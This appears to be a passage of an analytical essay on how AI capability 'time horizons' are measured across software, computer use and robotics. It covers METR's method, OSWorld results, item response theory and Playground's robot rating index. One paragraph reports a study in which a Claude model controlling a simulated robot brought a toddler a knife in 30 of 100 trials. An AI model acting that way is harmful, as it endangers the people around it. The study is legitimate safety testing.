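In its July 2025 comparison, METR fitted each benchmark separately. It used nine existing benchmarks with published scores and some estimate of human completion times. Where scores were broken down by task or difficulty level, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

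Horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model operates websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing about as fast but were roughly two years behind. Tesla's driving horizon grew much more slowly, though it measured time between failures rather than task length.

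METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If the software horizon is now a 40-hour week, a horizon three orders of magnitude shorter would be 2.4 minutes, about the length of a household chore.

The computer-use gap is less certain than it looks. For OSWorld, the main desktop benchmark, METR had to assume how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer, so the comparison could not show whether longer desktop tasks are harder. METR put getting task-by-task results for OSWorld and for RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, at the top of its list of future experiments.

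The slopes METR could measure varied a lot. The slope for competitive programming was much steeper than 0.6, and METR suspects that the hard programming questions are harder in ways other than length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the slope weakened as models approached the top score.

Success on video questions barely changed with the length of the video. Irrelevant footage might have hidden a relationship, so METR ran OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed for each answer. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. The same could be true of a physical task that takes longer only because glue has to dry.

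### The missing "ten-minute AGI"

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI asked why people were still writing their own emails if AI could do most tasks that take a person an hour. Its main answer was that METR's horizons were measured on software tasks and were weak evidence about other work. Tamay Besiroglu had shown how much the choice of domain matters by doing a similar analysis for chess, which gave programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The calculation relied on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to time, but those programs could not do office work, whatever the conversion.

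The essay's other two answers were that real tasks often need far more than 50% reliability and that they come bundled together. An AI system can write a polite reply to a job offer in seconds, but it doesn't know whether the person who got the offer wants the job. Similarly, a robot tidying a stranger's bedroom doesn't know what the owner wants done with a pile of papers on the floor.

Epoch AI also calls it absurd to conclude that an AI able to do every one-second task could do the whole economy's work. People can in principle split any job into one-second pieces, but the splitting itself creates a great deal of difficulty. Industrial engineers have split manual work this way in the MTM tables, which list motions of under two seconds each. A robot that could perform every motion in the tables would still need to choose the next motion and respond to slips.

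### How far computer use has caught up

Computer use is the best precedent for robotics, because it also began far behind software. When Epoch AI wrote its essay, the best systems completed just over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, while people completed about 73%, taking a median of 112 seconds per task. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86% and the top system of any kind at 90.2%, so these short tasks are close to solved.

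*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, replaced the short tasks with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long. One is an expense claim that requires a tutorial, a bank account, several receipts and an email that arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the short tasks but completed 20.6% of the workflows.

Those two scores allow a rough check on the slope METR had to assume. The odds of success fell from about 5:1 to about 1:4 over 5.6 doublings of task length, which gives a horizon of about 17 minutes and a β of 0.53, close to METR's 0.6. METR warns against estimating slopes from two benchmarks because they can differ in more than length, as these do. Still, the result is some evidence that length affects success in computer use much as it does in software.

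Computer use improved enormously in a year and a half, but software improved too, so the gap between them has hardly closed. The slightly older Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours, some 44 times the 17 minutes for computer use, though METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 means the ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 240. Later in the year, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the long workflows, according to Steel.dev, in a run with modified tasks and grading. That puts its computer-use horizon at about an hour. By then the best software agents were finishing tasks that take a person a working week, so the ratio was again around 40.

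Slowness is no longer the obstacle for agents on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, less than half the human median. Opus 4.8 and the other agents XLANG Lab tested failed because they dropped constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked. XLANG Lab also found that tasks people consider easy were often hard for the agents, and concluded that progress on time horizons carries over only partially.

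### A horizon for each domain

METR responds to the spread by reporting a separate horizon for each domain. This is the most defensible option as long as task length predicts difficulty within each domain. It preserves growth rates but loses the comparison of levels between domains, which an offset makes invalid anyway.

It is hard to decide what counts as a domain in physical work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots struggled in unstructured places while self-driving cars had reached mass deployment, so "physical" is clearly too broad. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research agenda, lists self-driving cars, military drones, industrial robots and humanoids as possible separate domains and leaves open how far progress in one carries over to the others.

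Manipulation may also be too broad a domain. In the humanoid tests by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart every time, but no model could reliably put a dish in a rack. If a tester split these tasks into two domains, the same reasoning would soon separate plates from glasses, and a domain with only one task has no range of task lengths over which to measure a slope. Drawing the boundaries after seeing the results would also make almost any set of tasks look orderly.

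A language model's results on text tasks can't replace the missing results on physical tasks. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in the same six everyday situations, both in text and with control of a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so this rate is weak evidence of how often it would happen in real homes. But the situation was the same in both forms, and the models often failed because they misinterpreted their surroundings.

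### An average weighted by economic share

An overall average would be more useful to someone interested in the whole economy, but nobody seems to have published one that includes physical work. The closest thing to a set of weights is an estimate in Epoch AI's essay that about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely.

Suppose that all remote work had the eight-hour horizon and everything else the one-minute horizon. This greatly overstates the horizon for remote work, much of which isn't software, and gives nurses and warehouse pickers the same horizon. The ordinary weighted average is then 2 hours 49 minutes. The geometric average, which suits a logarithmic scale better, is under nine minutes. If the software horizon doubled, the first average would also double, while the second would rise by only 27%. There is no obvious way to choose between them, and neither is the task length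 at which the system succeeds half the time on any particular kind of work.

Averaging success rates works better. With the same weights, the system's average success rate is 50% on four-minute tasks and 32% on one-hour tasks. These figures have a clear meaning if the weights reflect how much four-minute and one-hour work each domain contains. But they would change for reasons unrelated to ability. Once machines make some kind of work cheap, its share of total wages may shrink, and an average weighted by wages would then fall even though no machine had become less capable.

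### The shortest horizon as the limit

METR notes that the date when AI automates the whole economy, or its own research, probably depends on the skills it automates last. One could infer that only the shortest horizon matters.

When the parts of a job can't be separated, the system's weakest skill largely determines whether it finishes. If the hypothetical system must do four minutes of software work and then four minutes of manipulation, it completes the job 23% of the time, the same as for the manipulation alone. But most employers can split up the work, so a short horizon in manipulation limits full automation far more than it limits useful automation. If a person does the manipulation, the system finishes the software work 98% of the time, and the firm still saves half the labor.

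The domain with the shortest horizon today need not be the last to reach long horizons. A one-minute horizon that doubles every four months would take less than four years to overtake an eight-hour horizon that doubles every 20 months. METR's claim is about the *rate* of progress on the last skills, and it had only one short-horizon domain, computer use, from which to judge whether such domains catch up or stagnate.

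Physical work also has no natural shortest horizon. Threading a needle takes a person a few seconds, and if a robot usually fails at it, a domain limited to tasks like it has an even shorter horizon. The minimum of all the horizons would also mix two opposite quantities, because h is normally the length below which the system succeeds, but in a domain with a reversal it is the length above which the system succeeds.

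### Physical work without a human clock

The remaining option is to stop timing people on physical tasks. Epoch AI's February review in effect did this by rating each robot task on reliability, speed, cost and transfer. METR also allows for this, suggesting that where longer tasks aren't harder, a percentage score may be more informative than a time horizon, and speed or productivity gains may matter more economically.

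*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a roadmap from the group Grid Robotics, proposes four levels based on how much responsibility a person can hand over to a robot. The robot executes a single action at the first level, completes a task at the second, and coordinates a workflow at the third. At the fourth, it fills a standing role, such as taking charge of breakfast in a household.

The ladder fits how an owner would think about a robot. It also separates a role from a single task even when the role consists entirely of short tasks, a difference that human time misses. But like human time, it doesn't reliably measure how difficult something is for a robot. Turning a key in an unfamiliar lock is a first-level action, yet a robot that can coordinate a whole workflow of easy deliveries may fail at it. Four levels are also too few to show a trend, since a robot could become ten times more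 reliable at second-level tasks without moving up a level.

### Difficulty fitted from results

Test designers have a way to get a finer scale without a clock. Item response theory, which they use for school exams, gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, and fits both to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

METR's formula is the special case in which a task's difficulty is β·log₂ t and a system's ability is β·log₂ h. The general version estimates difficulty from the results instead of calculating it from t.

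For example, suppose robot A picks up a coin 50% of the time and mops a floor 73% of the time, while robot B manages 73% and 88%. The log-odds are 0 and 1 for A, and 1 and 2 for B. So B is one unit more able than A, and picking up the coin is one unit harder than mopping the floor, regardless of how long either task takes a person. In the pooled example, the four-minute manipulation task is 5.3 units harder than the four-minute software task. The offset is now treated as a difference in difficulty, so it no longer distorts the curve.

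The Epoch Capabilities Index is a scale of this general kind, but it rates AI models without using human times. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a Bayesian version of the index with better-founded error margins.

Extending such a scale to robots requires systems that attempt both software and physical tasks. A factory arm can't fix bugs, so its results don't link coding to picking, but language models that control robots now provide that link. A single ability number also assumes that the same tasks are hard for every system, which is already false in robotics. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a simulated test in which four leading language models clearly beat dedicated robot policies at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a dedicated policy at general manipulation, such as opening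 doors and pouring. Which type of system is more able therefore depends on the mix of tasks, much as the pooled horizon did.

One remedy is to give each domain a separate ability score, but that brings back the problem of where to draw the boundaries. The units also have no meaning outside the test. A laundry owner who is told that a robot has improved by 1.5 units can't tell how many hours of work it could take over. It is also hard to anchor the scale by testing people, because a person who completes every task has no finite ability score.

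After fitting each task's difficulty, researchers can plot it against human completion time to test the link between the two rather than assume it. An offset would appear as two parallel lines, a weak slope as a nearly flat cloud, and a reversal as a downward-sloping line. This test needs both human times and results for each task, but *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks for AI agents, found only a small set of benchmarks that report human times directly.

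### Playground's index

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* argues that it's very hard to tell which robot policies are better, partly because robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards. The company Playground tries to address this with its Robot Intelligence Index, which compares policies in pairs.

The index works like chess ratings. A lead of 400 points means 10 times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark, so with ratings R_A and R_B the odds are

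10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

and every 120 points doubles them. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published on 23 November, GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2051. The reference point is π0, a policy from Physical Intelligence that led the index in October 2024 with about 1250. The difference of some 800 points gives Astra odds of about 100 to 1.

For two years, the leader's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Language models hold the top two places, with Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second. Nine of the top ten policies came out within three months. Playground has also followed five benchmarks since January 2025. The best policy could do 17% of their tasks with at least 80% reliability in August 2025, 25% in August 2026 and 43% in November 2026.

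The five-week doubling time rests on very few releases. The lead stayed near 20 to 1 until Fable 5.2 raised it to 50 to 1 and Astra, released within eight days of Fable 5.2, raised it to about 100 to 1. These two models account for essentially all the growth since the start of September. Dedicated robot policies also improved, but only at the old five-month pace. The two jumps may well be the start of a new trend, but they are too few to give a reliable doubling time.

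Being 100 times as likely to win a comparison also doesn't make Astra 100 times as likely to finish a task. A policy that reliably completes 3% of tasks will outscore one that reliably completes 2% almost every time, and its rating will be far higher, although neither policy is useful.

On RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots, Playground reports that the best language model completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model tokens. The benchmark builds on *RoboDojo* (2026), which tests policies in simulation and on real hardware. Some of the *RoboDojo* tasks require precise insertion, and others use instructions the policy has never seen.

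Those 30 minutes appear to include failed attempts. Playground estimates that if the pace since September holds for a year, the success rate will reach nine in ten, and the time and cost will drop to about three minutes and $12, purely because the model fails less often. This is possible only if a single attempt already takes about three minutes and costs about $12, and the model needs ten attempts on average for each success.

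Playground gives no human times, and their absence matters most here. If a person earning $30 an hour takes two minutes to do one of these tasks, the labor costs a dollar and the model costs 115 times as much. If the person takes an hour, the model costs about four times as much, but the rating is the same.

The cost also depends on whether the model has to keep running while the robot works. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports that programs developed with Opus 5.5 achieved a 92.1% success rate across eight tasks on a real two-armed robot, without live help from the model. A factory that repeats such a task thousands of times would pay for the programming once.

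Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits if developers treat its index as the standard. One competitor for that position, the startup Robocurve, states on its Y Combinator page that whoever builds the trusted measure of robot ability will become the reference for everyone else.

Some evidence supports rankings of this kind. NVIDIA found that the order of policies on its own benchmark correlates strongly with their order on RoboArena, which uses real robots. Language models' scores are less settled because they depend on the software around the model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out that different teams testing Astra on RoboDojo gave it different task knowledge and allowed it different numbers of actions. In the tests that Wallstreetcn describes, removing feedback about movement errors cut success at following instructions from 90% to 80% and raised the average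 time from 33 minutes to 58. A pairwise index could record the effect of such a change in setup as a difference between models.

### If robots catch up

Playground's results include the best sign so far that the offset between software and robot control can shrink. Across 21 language models, the better coders were usually better at controlling robots (rank correlation 0.81), which makes sense because they control the robots by writing code. But Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict based on models released before October, a difference equivalent to nine times the odds. Fable 5.2 is 190 points above the same trend. Playground attributes these gaps to companies training the models specifically for robots, but acknowledges that public results can't settle the cause.

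Whether the offset disappears depends on which pace continues. In Playground's fast projection, success on the hardest tasks rises from one in ten to nine in ten within a year, which multiplies the odds of success by 81. With a slope of 0.6, that equals 7.3 doublings of the manipulation horizon. The software horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, would gain 3.3 doublings in the same year. The 480-fold gap in the invented example would therefore shrink to about 30-fold in a year and, at the same rates, close a little over a year later. In the slow projection, success rises only to about one in four, which equals 1.8 doublings, so the gap would nearly triple.

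Both calculations assume a slope of 0.6 for manipulation, which no good measurement supports. If the slope β is 0.2, the same 81-fold rise in the odds means 22 doublings. Over one year, the manipulation horizon would grow from one minute to nearly eight years, and the chart would show robots overtaking software by a huge margin. A narrowing gap between horizons is therefore weak evidence that robots are catching up unless someone has also measured the slope.

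Catch-up would not necessarily make a weak slope steeper. If every task's odds of success improved by the same factor, the horizon would grow but the slope would not change. The slope would get steeper only if brief, difficult acts improved more than the rest, so that failure depended mainly on the number of steps. Playground provides slight evidence of this. The leading policy made no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but over the next three months its odds of success on them rose 21-fold, compared with a little over ninefold for the whole index.

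The hint may be misleading, since precision tasks can be long or short, and Playground doesn't report their lengths. In the same month, Artificial Analysis still found failures on brief acts, such as putting one dish in a rack. On GPQA Diamond, the slope faded as models improved, because the strongest ones did nearly as well on long questions as on short ones. The slope on a household benchmark could also go from being weak because grasping is hard to being impossible to measure because robots succeed at almost every task.
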